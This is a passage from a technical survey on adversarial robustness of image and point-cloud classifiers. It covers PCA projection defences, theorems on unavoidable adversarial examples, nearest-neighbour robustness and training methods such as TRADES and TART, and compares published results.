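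A fixed attack can do more against a restricted family of classifiers, because the family may not contain anything close to h. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) treats the attack as a game in which the attacker moves first. If the classifier can be any function, the attacker's best move is to make the label as uncertain as possible given the perturbed image. If the classifier must be linear, the best move is to shift the class means, even when the images still show their true class. On Tramèr and colleagues' digits with added coloured pixels, for example, perturbations that fooled a linear model had no effect on a quadratic one. But the game's attack isn't model-free, since the attacker trains a representative classifier from the family.

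### A classifier that projects its input first

If the data lie in a flat subspace, it is easy to build a classifier that perpendicular perturbations can't affect. Subtract the mean from the data, let v₁, …, v_d be the principal components with positive variance, and define

Px = Σᵢ≤d (vᵢ·x) vᵢ

P keeps the part of x that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. Now take any accurate classifier f and use f(Px) in its place. The accuracy stays the same because Px = x for every data point. If n is perpendicular to the subspace, Pn is zero, so

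f(P(x + n)) = f(Px + Pn) = f(Px)

This is true for every sign, mixture and length of n. In the two-input example, P sets x₂ to zero and the score x₁ + k·x₂ becomes x₁, so a classifier with k = 10 becomes as robust as one with k = 0. The defender needs only the same PCA that the attacker uses.

A projection classifier is completely immune to perpendicular perturbations, even though its class regions have as many dimensions as the input space. This immunity therefore doesn't require low-dimensional class regions, which Salvatore and colleagues consider a likely condition for robustness.

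Projection doesn't protect against perturbations within the subspace, because P leaves them unchanged and f(Px) responds to them as f does. Some of these perturbations can still be perpendicular to the data manifold if it is curved. For example, a step along a circle's radius is perpendicular to the circle but stays in its plane. P also removes any change perpendicular to the subspace, so if that change is large enough to alter the true class, f(Px) returns the wrong label.

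Errors in estimating the subspace can also cause misclassification, even without an attack. Suppose the defender's estimate of the data line in the two-input example slopes down by 6 degrees. The projection then moves the point (1, 0) to about (0.99, −0.10), and the old classifier with k = 10 gives it a score of −0.05, which is wrong. Training a new classifier on the projected points fixes this and gives k a magnitude of tan 6°, or about 0.1. A perpendicular step then has to be almost 10 long to change the label.

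The error may be larger if someone has tampered with the data used for PCA. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) gives an algorithm for this case. It either finds a projection close to the best robust one for the original data, or reports that the data have been substantially altered or had no good projection to begin with.

Photographs vary a little along nearly every component, so a defender who removes many directions also discards some information. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) used low-dimensional representations to train networks with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their guarantees for L2 perturbations were better than those of the leading methods of the time.

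### Projecting onto a curved manifold

For a curved manifold, the classifier can replace each input with the nearest point on the manifold and return the label that f gives that point. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove that this keeps at least half of the robustness f has on the manifold.

Suppose f gives the same label to every point on the manifold within a distance r of the image x, and an attacker moves x to x′. Let x* be the point on the manifold nearest to x′. Since x* is at least as close to x′ as x is, the distance from x to x* is at most twice the length of the perturbation. If the perturbation is shorter than r/2, x* is less than r away from x and has the same label. A perpendicular step has no effect as long as x is still the nearest point on the manifold, because then x* = x.

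The benefit of projection depends on the network. Fawzi and colleagues measured robustness on images from a generative model trained on photographs of house numbers. They report the size of perturbation that is enough to fool a network on a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical image length. For a small LeNet, it was 3.3% along the manifold and 0.39% in any direction. The theorem would guarantee about 1.65% after projection, roughly four times the unrestricted value. For a ResNet-101, the figures were 3.1% and 1.4%, so the guaranteed value would be only about a tenth higher than the unrestricted one.

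In practice the defender also needs an accurate model of the manifold and a reliable way to find the nearest point on it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists a defence based on a generative model among the many that attackers had already broken.

### Theorems about all classifiers

These two 2018 papers prove that every classifier is vulnerable to small changes, but only for data that are spread out in particular ways. Their titles suggest a broader result, that robust classifiers can't exist.

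Shafahi and colleagues assume that each class has a bounded probability density on a sphere or in a cube. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, let U be the largest density of a class, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then at least a share

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

of its images are either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label. The proof uses the fact that in high dimensions, nearly all points are close to any region that fills half the space.

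If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2. With ε = 1, at least 99.94% of the images in one of the classes are vulnerable or already misclassified. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so this ε allows an average change of only about 0.018 per number.

Photographs are far more concentrated than this. If every input number in a class used only half of its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee until ε was about 18. A typical photograph is only about 14 away from the average one. For images on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee for any ε.

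Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to each pixel thickens the manifold and makes U finite, but U can still be enormous. Suppose the images fill a flat 100-dimensional slice parallel to the sides of the cube, and the noise changes each number by up to 0.1. U is then about 5²⁹⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a similar objection to such proofs, which is that natural images may be a tiny part of the region that a network assigns to their class and may lie far from that region's boundary.

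Fawzi and colleagues allow the data to lie on a low-dimensional manifold. They assume that a smooth generator g produces each image from a list z of d random numbers that follow normal distributions, and that changing z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images that an attacker can push into another predicted class with a perturbation of size η or less is at least

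1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

With η = 2L, this is 83%. If L is 1 and a typical image has length √d, a perturbation of this size is a fifth of the image's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

The theorem concerns perturbations between images that the generator can produce, which run along the data manifold, so it gives no reason to expect perpendicular perturbations to work. Its limit on robustness is also far above what trained networks achieve. For the house numbers, the limit was 36% of the image length, compared with 1.4% for the ResNet-101. Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the limit is probably too high, but most of these networks' fragility seems to come from something the theorem doesn't describe.

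### Why the theorems don't give an attacker a fixed attack

Both theorems imply that every classifier has small perturbations that change its label, but these perturbations can differ between classifiers. A model-free attack would need one perturbation rule that works for all of them. For example, the two-input classifiers with k = 10 and k = −10 are both vulnerable to small perpendicular perturbations, but in opposite directions.

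The theorems also define an adversarial example by a change in the classifier's label, whether or not the true class changes, so they apply even to the correct labelling rule h. If two classes fill the two halves of a high-dimensional sphere, most points are close to the true boundary, and a small step moves them into the other class. This doesn't conflict with the argument that h is robust to every adversarial perturbation, because these steps change the true class.

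Fawzi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could, in principle, fool different classifiers with a single perturbation. They prove that if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the data, most images have a small perturbation that changes both classifiers' labels. The guaranteed share of images is the value from the earlier formula minus 2δ, as long as no class is too large.

But the perturbation in the theorem's proof depends on both classifiers, and the perturbed image is another point on the data manifold. If both classifiers are perfectly accurate, δ is zero and the theorem still applies, so the perturbed image must belong to another class. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a shared weakness from a real change of class.

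### When robust classifiers exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask which data allow a classifier to resist every L2 perturbation of size ε, including those of an attacker who adapts to it. They prove that if a classifier achieves this with an error rate of at most δ, some class must have at least a share 1 − δ of its images inside a set of volume

C · exp(−nε)

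where n is the number of inputs and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the exponential factor is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is because a robust classifier's images have to stay at least ε inside the class region, and removing a layer of thickness ε takes away almost all of the volume in high dimensions. The same concentration that makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues empty is therefore usually necessary for robustness.

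Concentration alone isn't enough for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k needs a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attack. It generally labels points within ε of Sₖ as class k. In the two-input example, the sets are the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for any ε below 1.

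They also give an example on the sphere studied by Shafahi and colleagues. The points of one class are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.1 from a pole, and the other class fills the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the two. With ε = 0.01, only the outermost tenth of the first class is at risk. The second class is hardly at risk in high dimensions, because nearly all of it lies close to the equator. If the classes are equally common, the error rate under attack is about 5%.

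These results don't provide a general training method, but Pal and colleagues construct a classifier for the special case in which each class lies close to its own flat subspace. The classifier describes an input as a combination of a few training points and takes the label from those points. The certified region around an input is a polyhedron, which can extend much further in some directions than in others. The method assumes clean training data that lie exactly on the subspaces, but real images may not satisfy this.

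When each class has its own subspace, a perturbation perpendicular to an image's class subspace can still cause a misclassification. Suppose one class lies on the x₁ axis and the other on the x₂ axis. Moving the point (1, 0) up by 1.1 is perpendicular to its own class's axis, but leaves it closer to the other class's axis than to its own. A classifier that returns the class of the nearest axis then misclassifies it. Projecting onto the subspace that contains all the data doesn't remove the perturbation, because that subspace is the whole plane.

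### Equal accuracy, different robustness

An accurate classifier can still respond to low-variance directions. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) altered a trained network for recognising house numbers so that it responded strongly to components along which the images hardly vary. Its test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 size of the perturbations that fooled it fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of about 22. This shows that an accurate network can be extremely fragile, but not that ordinary training produces one.

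Testing with random noise may not reveal such a weakness either. According to *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), even a small gap between the data and the decision boundary can keep random perturbations from exposing the weakness. The same gap would protect the network from an attacker who picks a direction at random.

Training also affects how far real classifiers fall short of the theoretical limits. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by repeating each pixel and proved that the smallest L2 perturbation sufficient to fool every classifier grows in proportion to the image's side length. But ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained networks followed the predicted pattern. Bhagoji and colleagues found that even the best robustly trained networks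 fell further below the limit as the allowed perturbation grew, especially on CIFAR-10.

Since equally accurate classifiers can differ this much, the threat from a model-free attack depends in practice on which classifiers people actually train.

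## Which trained classifiers resist perpendicular perturbations?

An attacker who has the network can use any perturbation that a model-free attacker can compute. For a given size limit, a classifier's accuracy under any model-free attack therefore can't be lower than its accuracy under the strongest possible white-box attack. If a network still classifies half of its test images correctly under the worst possible changes of up to 8 out of 255, no pattern of that size built from principal components can reduce its accuracy below half.

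For a network with ordinary training, worst-case accuracy is usually close to zero, so a white-box test can't show whether a model-free attack would work. Real attacks also miss some successful perturbations, so measured accuracy is higher than the true worst-case accuracy.

### Training on projected images

In 2020 Li and colleagues designed a training method to shrink the perpendicular part of the gradient. It changes only the training images:

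1. Compute the mean and the principal components of the training set.
2. In each image, keep the first d components and set the rest to zero.
3. Add random noise to the next m components, with a standard deviation c times that of the original images along each one.
4. Rebuild the image and train on it with its usual label.

They set m and c to 10. At test time the network receives unprocessed images. Unlike the projection classifier f(Px), it has no step that removes perpendicular perturbations, so it has to learn to ignore them.

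In the two-input example, suppose x₂ is random noise with standard deviation s instead of always being zero. The noise then shifts the score x₁ + k·x₂ by about k·s, regardless of the label, so training can lower the loss by reducing k.

The table shows the results for DenseNet on CIFAR-10. The perturbation sizes are average L2 norms from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Li and colleagues ran with full access to each trained network. The last two columns are estimates of the gradient's length within a group of components, calculated as the gradient's average length times the square root of the group's share.

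| Training | Clean error | Perturbation needed | PCA proportion (d = 300) | Gradient along components 1–300 | Gradient along components 801–3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 5.92% | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.211 |
| projected, d = 800 | 6.97% | 0.160 | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| projected with noise, d = 800 | 8.82% | 0.208 | 0.460 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| projected, d = 300 | 11.71% | 0.256 | 0.713 | 0.063 | 0.012 |
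| projected with noise, d = 300 | 16.53% | 0.308 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| TRADES | 21.22% | 0.664 | 0.416 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Projection with noise at d = 300 more than tripled the perturbation needed, but it also nearly tripled the clean error.

Projection at d = 800 removed only 0.60% of the variance, but it cut the gradient along the removed components to a quarter of its length and raised the perturbation needed by 78%. The ordinary DenseNet had probably learned to use faint patterns in those components, which projection took away. Leftover starting weights don't easily explain the change, because in the two-layer networks of Melamed and colleagues, training never changes the weights along a component that has no variance, so removing the variance shouldn't help. This argument is not conclusive for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, so training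 can change its response to patterns that never appear in the data.

The shared filters may also explain why noise in only ten components reduced the gradient along thousands of others. Li and colleagues suggest that when a filter stops responding to one pattern, it also stops responding to similar ones.

They didn't run a model-free attack, but the last column indicates how well one would work. To first order, a random mixture of the last 2,272 components changes the loss of the network with projection and noise at d = 800 about one-fourteenth as much as it changes the ordinary network's loss.

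### Why TRADES is more robust

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for misclassifying an image and for giving different outputs for the image and a perturbed copy. The perturbations needed to fool the DenseNet trained this way were more than twice as large as those needed to fool the best projected network, although the DenseNet's PCA proportion was less than half as high.

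The PCA proportion describes the gradient's direction, not its length. Along the first 300 components, the projected networks have a gradient of 0.058 to 0.095, longer than the ordinary network's 0.050. An attacker who can see the gradient uses that part. TRADES shortens that part to 0.006, and its gradient along the last 2,272 components is also the shortest in the table. It therefore seems to resist low-variance perturbations at least as well as the networks Li and colleagues trained for that purpose, and it resists high-variance ones too. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, writing that their approach can't address robustness along the manifold and that PCA only roughly approximates the manifold.

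The gradient lengths overstate the advantage of TRADES. Its whole gradient is about a seventh as long as that of the projected network with noise at d = 300, but the perturbation is only about twice as large. The distance to the boundary also depends on how far the score has to fall, and adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident.

The projected DenseNet had a lower clean error than the TRADES one, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to projection. On Wide-ResNet the clean errors were almost equal, at 19.09% for projection with noise at d = 300 and 19.37% for TRADES. The perturbations needed to fool the networks were 0.320 and 0.725 respectively, so adversarial training with TRADES was clearly the better choice at that level of accuracy. Projection at d = 800 improves robustness less but also loses less accuracy.

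The strength of the attack matters as well. Li and colleagues combined projection with MMC, a loss that pulls an image's features in the layer before the output towards a fixed centre for its class. They then attacked the networks with PGD at an L-infinity limit of 8 out of 255, using 10 steps and then 50:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.5% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
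| MMC | 92.5% | 25.6% | 9.2% |
| MMC, projected to d = 300 | 87.9% | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| adversarial | 84.0% | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| adversarial with MMC | 83.3% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

The extra steps lowered the projected network's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of the network with plain adversarial training by less than 2. The projected network's 29.2% is therefore probably still well above the lowest accuracy an attack could reach, and the other network's 48.9% is probably closer to its minimum.

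Adversarial training also protects mainly against the measure of size that it uses. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that no single boundary is best for every measure, using two concentric spheres as an example. With radii of 1 and 3, the boundary most robust to L2 perturbations is a sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from each class. The boundary most robust to L-infinity perturbations comes much closer to the inner sphere at some points. With d inputs, the L2 distance at a pole of that sphere is

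(−2 + √(28 + 8d)) / (d + 3)

which is 0.26 for 100 inputs. The step runs along the radius, so it is exactly perpendicular to the inner sphere. A classifier can thus be the best possible under an L-infinity limit and still give way to a short perpendicular step. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this result to explain an earlier test in which an MNIST network with L-infinity adversarial training fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks.

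### Nearest neighbours and codimension

A nearest-neighbour classifier returns the label of the training point closest to the input. If all the data lie in a flat subspace, it ignores perpendicular perturbations without any special training. For an input x, a training point xᵢ and a perpendicular step n,

‖x + n − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖n‖²

The step adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the nearest training point stays the same however many perpendicular directions there are.

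Photographs don't lie on a flat manifold, but a weaker version of the result still holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier. A step n changes the difference between the squared distances to xᵢ and xⱼ by −2n·(xᵢ − xⱼ). This change is small along a low-variance component because training points are close together in that direction. In CIFAR-10, a step along a typical component among the last 2,272 has about 1/35 the effect of an equally long step along a typical component among the first 300. Low-variance components are therefore the worst choice for attacking this classifier. However, nearest neighbours on raw pixels are far less accurate than a network on photographs like these.

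Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare how much data nearest neighbours and adversarial training need. Let r be the smallest distance from the data to a point equally close to two classes, and suppose every point of the manifold is within δ of a training point. They prove that nearest neighbours correctly classify everything within ε of the manifold if

δ ≤ 2(r − ε)

A point within ε of its own class's manifold is at most ε + δ from a training point of that class and at least 2r − ε from every other class, so its own class is the nearest when δ < 2(r − ε). Adversarial training, modeled as an algorithm that guarantees the right label only within r of each training point, needs δ ≤ r − ε, so its training points must be twice as dense.

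In many dimensions, a factor of two in spacing makes a large difference to the number of training points needed. For two parallel flat sheets a distance of 2 apart, the exact conditions on the spacing δ are δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε) for nearest neighbours and δ ≤ √(1 − ε²) for the model of adversarial training. With ε = 0.5, the second condition requires about 1.6 times finer spacing, which takes about 135 times as many training points on ten-dimensional sheets.

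The experiment used two-dimensional sheets with 450 training points at a spacing of δ = 1. These conditions guarantee that a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct under any attack of size up to ε = 0.75, in any codimension, but they guarantee nothing for the model of adversarial training. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors in the experiment. Networks trained against PGD with an L2 limit of 1 failed on perturbations smaller than that limit, and the size needed to fool them shrank as the codimension grew.

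The choice of test points favours this result. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested at the centres of the grid squares, which are 1 away from the nearest training points. Even a tiny perpendicular step from there leaves the region where their model guarantees the right label. They also prove that the balls of radius 1 around the training points cover a vanishing share of the space within 1 of the sheets. With 500 inputs, the share is at most 0.7%. But in high dimensions almost all of that space is near its outer edge. The balls still cover about 96% of the points at a perpendicular distance of 0.5 from each sheet, whatever the codimension.

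If gaps between the balls are the only cause of the problem, denser data should remove it. With 6,498 training points, the model of adversarial training would be safe up to ε = 0.97. The real networks improved with more data, mainly at low codimension, but remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 training points. Some of the shortfall is therefore probably due to training failing to produce the right label even inside the balls.

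Khoury and Hadfield-Menell perturbed MNIST images to fool an adversarially trained network, with an L-infinity limit of 0.5. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, but nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy when they transferred the same perturbations to it. They also built an attack for nearest neighbours, which repeatedly finds the training images closest to the input and moves the input away from those in its own class and towards the others. This attack fooled nearest neighbours but not the adversarially trained network.

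That attack uses labelled data but no network, so it was in effect a model-free attack on the network, though it didn't use principal components. It was a white-box attack on nearest neighbours, because the training data are that classifier's whole model. Some of the perturbed digits had begun to look like another class, so the network's resistance isn't purely a success. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say most people would read one of these digits as an 8, but the network classified it as a 0 with a confidence of 0.91.

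Directions taken from the data did work against the same kind of network when the attacker could query it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell moved each digit towards every other test image in turn, as far as an L-infinity limit of 0.3 allowed, and checked the network's label each time. This reduced its accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.79% for the best white-box attack at the time. The attack needs no gradient, but it relies on thousands of queries to find the few directions that work. Those directions point towards other images instead of away from the data.

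### Should training include perpendicular perturbations?

Two groups that separate the tangent and perpendicular parts of a perturbation give almost opposite advice about training. Yi, Lai and Li (2024) argue in *TART* that training on perturbations with a large perpendicular part shifts the decision boundary too far and reduces clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who split adversarial risk into normal and on-manifold parts, suggest that training against perpendicular perturbations alone could improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

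TART, a training method from Yi and colleagues, first uses an autoencoder to estimate a tangent space for each training image, as Shamir and colleagues do. During training, it computes an adversarial perturbation for every image in a batch and measures the length of the perturbation's tangent part. The network trains on perturbed versions of the half of the images whose perturbations have the longest tangent parts, and on unperturbed versions of the other half.

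The TART paper adds its method to four kinds of adversarial training for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, including MART, which gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong, and GAIRAT, which gives extra weight to images close to the decision boundary. It tests the networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, at an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with TART | Under AutoAttack | Under AutoAttack with TART |
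|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard adversarial | 81.76% | 83.73% | 35.89% | 36.58% |
| TRADES | 79.85% | 81.95% | 37.80% | 38.26% |
| MART | 80.18% | 84.31% | 34.28% | 35.86% |
| GAIRAT | 81.67% | 83.47% | 36.03% | 36.26% |

A network with ordinary training had 90.86% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack. All the robust accuracies are fairly low, probably in part because Yi and colleagues didn't use shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. TART computes its tangent spaces in advance, and such copies would change them.

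TART consistently raises clean accuracy, but this doesn't show that perpendicular perturbations are the harmful ones. It leaves half of each batch unperturbed, which alone could raise clean accuracy. The remaining perturbations are also mostly perpendicular, so TART trains on fewer perpendicular perturbations rather than switching to tangent ones. For a VGG-16 network with ordinary training, Yi and colleagues measured angles of 57 to 81 degrees between perturbations and the tangent space. Even at 57 degrees, 70% of the squared length is perpendicular.

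Their theoretical argument doesn't settle the question either. It shows that the error rates on clean and training images differ by at most four times the total variation distance between the two image distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. If half of the training images leave the manifold, this distance is about 0.5, however small the perturbations are. The limit is then about 2, which is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

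Yi and colleagues ran a more informative, controlled test on simulated data. They placed points on a hemisphere in up to 400 dimensions, where they knew the tangent spaces exactly, and compared TART with a reversed version that trains on the perturbations with the smallest tangential components. TART had higher clean accuracy in every setting. With 100 dimensions, four classes and a perturbation limit of 0.03, its clean accuracy was 96.0% against 91.7% for the reversed version, and its accuracy under PGD was 63.0% against 55.9%. But with 400 dimensions and a limit of 0.05, the reversed version was more robust, at 30.0% against 24.9%.

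Zhang and colleagues base their suggestion on their theorem that adversarial risk is at most the standard risk plus the on-manifold risk when the normal risk is zero. They trained small networks on points from a circle and a flat square, some against perpendicular or on-manifold perturbations, and found that the bound held for all of them. But a proven bound must hold for any classifier that meets its conditions, so this doesn't show which kind of training is better. On real images, they attacked an ordinary ResNet18 but did not train one against perpendicular perturbations.

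The right advice depends on whether perpendicular directions help to predict the class. In the two-input example they don't, so training against steps along x₂ reduces k without lowering accuracy. They do help in an example from Yi and colleagues, where two classes form noisy circles, one inside the other, and also differ along a third input. Standard adversarial training raised robustness from 56% to 77% but lowered accuracy from 100% to 92%. With TART, accuracy was 96% and robustness was 79%.

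For photographs, the closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who added noise to low-variance components, a form of perpendicular training with random steps. The noise raised DenseNet's clean error from 6.97% to 8.82% at d = 800 and from 11.71% to 16.53% at d = 300. Robustness to low-variance perturbations therefore came with higher clean error on CIFAR-10, at least with this method.

### Point clouds

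A point cloud describes an object by the coordinates of points on its surface. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, attribute the fragility of point-cloud networks to a mismatch between the object's surface and the network's internal features. Their method, MAPR, gives the network extra information about each point, such as the local curvature. It also penalises large changes in the network's output between two slightly rotated and jittered copies of an object that have nearly the same geometry.

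Alonso and colleagues use "manifold" to mean the object's surface in three dimensions, not the data manifold. Sliding a point along that surface produces another valid scan of the same object. A cloud of 2,048 points has 6,144 input coordinates, and its points can slide in 4,096 independent ways. If every such scan counts as real data, the data manifold has at least two thirds as many dimensions as the input space, whereas for photographs the fraction is tiny. They also want a classifier to respond strongly when points leave the surface, since that changes the object's shape. Their results are therefore weak evidence about perpendicular perturbations in general.

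Across five architectures and eight attacks, accuracy on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed shapes, averaged 47.0% with ordinary training, 57.5% with adversarial training and 67.1% with MAPR. On ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects, it averaged 25.9%, 31.6% and 34.8%, respectively.

Most of the attacks used the gradient of the network under attack, and none was model-free. The closest to model-free was a transfer attack that averages the gradients of several surrogate models. MAPR raised the average accuracy under this attack from 27% to 47% on ModelNet40, but on ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects, accuracy was about 12% with or without MAPR. For PointMLP, one of the five architectures, MAPR lowered accuracy on ScanObjectNN from 18.3% to 8.2%. MAPR therefore protected against white-box attacks on ScanObjectNN but not against perturbations computed from other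 models, although both use gradients.

### Removing perturbations at test time

A defender can also clean each input before classifying it, without changing the network. If the cleaning step is a linear projection P, an attacker who knows about it can easily adapt. The gradient of f(Px) with respect to x is P∇f(Px), which lies in the subspace that P keeps, so PGD on the combined classifier uses none of its size limit on the directions that P removes. A PCA projection gave a convolutional network no extra robustness against Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attacks.

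Projection onto a curved manifold is harder to attack because finding the nearest point usually takes a search that has no simple gradient. But this difficulty may only hide the network's weakness. Li and colleagues write that defences which transform or randomise the input usually obscure the gradient in this way, and adaptive attacks can break them. They say Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model, relies partly on obscured gradients.

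Gupte and colleagues tried a different kind of projection in 2022, applying PCA to the rows of a single image. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 224 data points with 672 numbers each. Their defence removes components one at a time, starting with the least important, until the network's label changes, and then returns the new label. They use a separate detector to select the images to treat.

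They tested the defence with a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of adversarial images for which the defence recovered the correct label. For comparison, the last column gives the share recovered by skipping PCA and returning the class with the network's second-highest score.

| Attack and size limit | Correct label recovered | Second-highest class is correct |
|---|---|---|
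| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 96.4% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| FGSM, 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where the true class still has the second-highest score. The perfect result against this attack therefore has little to do with principal components. Against PGD, the projection does help, since it recovers many labels that choosing the class with the second-highest score doesn't.

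The defence also replaces a right label with a wrong one whenever the detector flags an unperturbed image that the network had classified correctly. For FGSM at a limit of 0.03, the better of two detectors was right on only 72% of the test images.

All these attacks targeted the undefended network. None was built from principal components without a model, and Li, Yi and Alonso and their colleagues didn't test their defences against such an attack either. Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knew about the defence could get around it. One way would be to push the input further past the boundary until the true class no longer ranks second. FGSM at a limit of 0.5 already comes close to defeating the defence, although it wasn't designed to.
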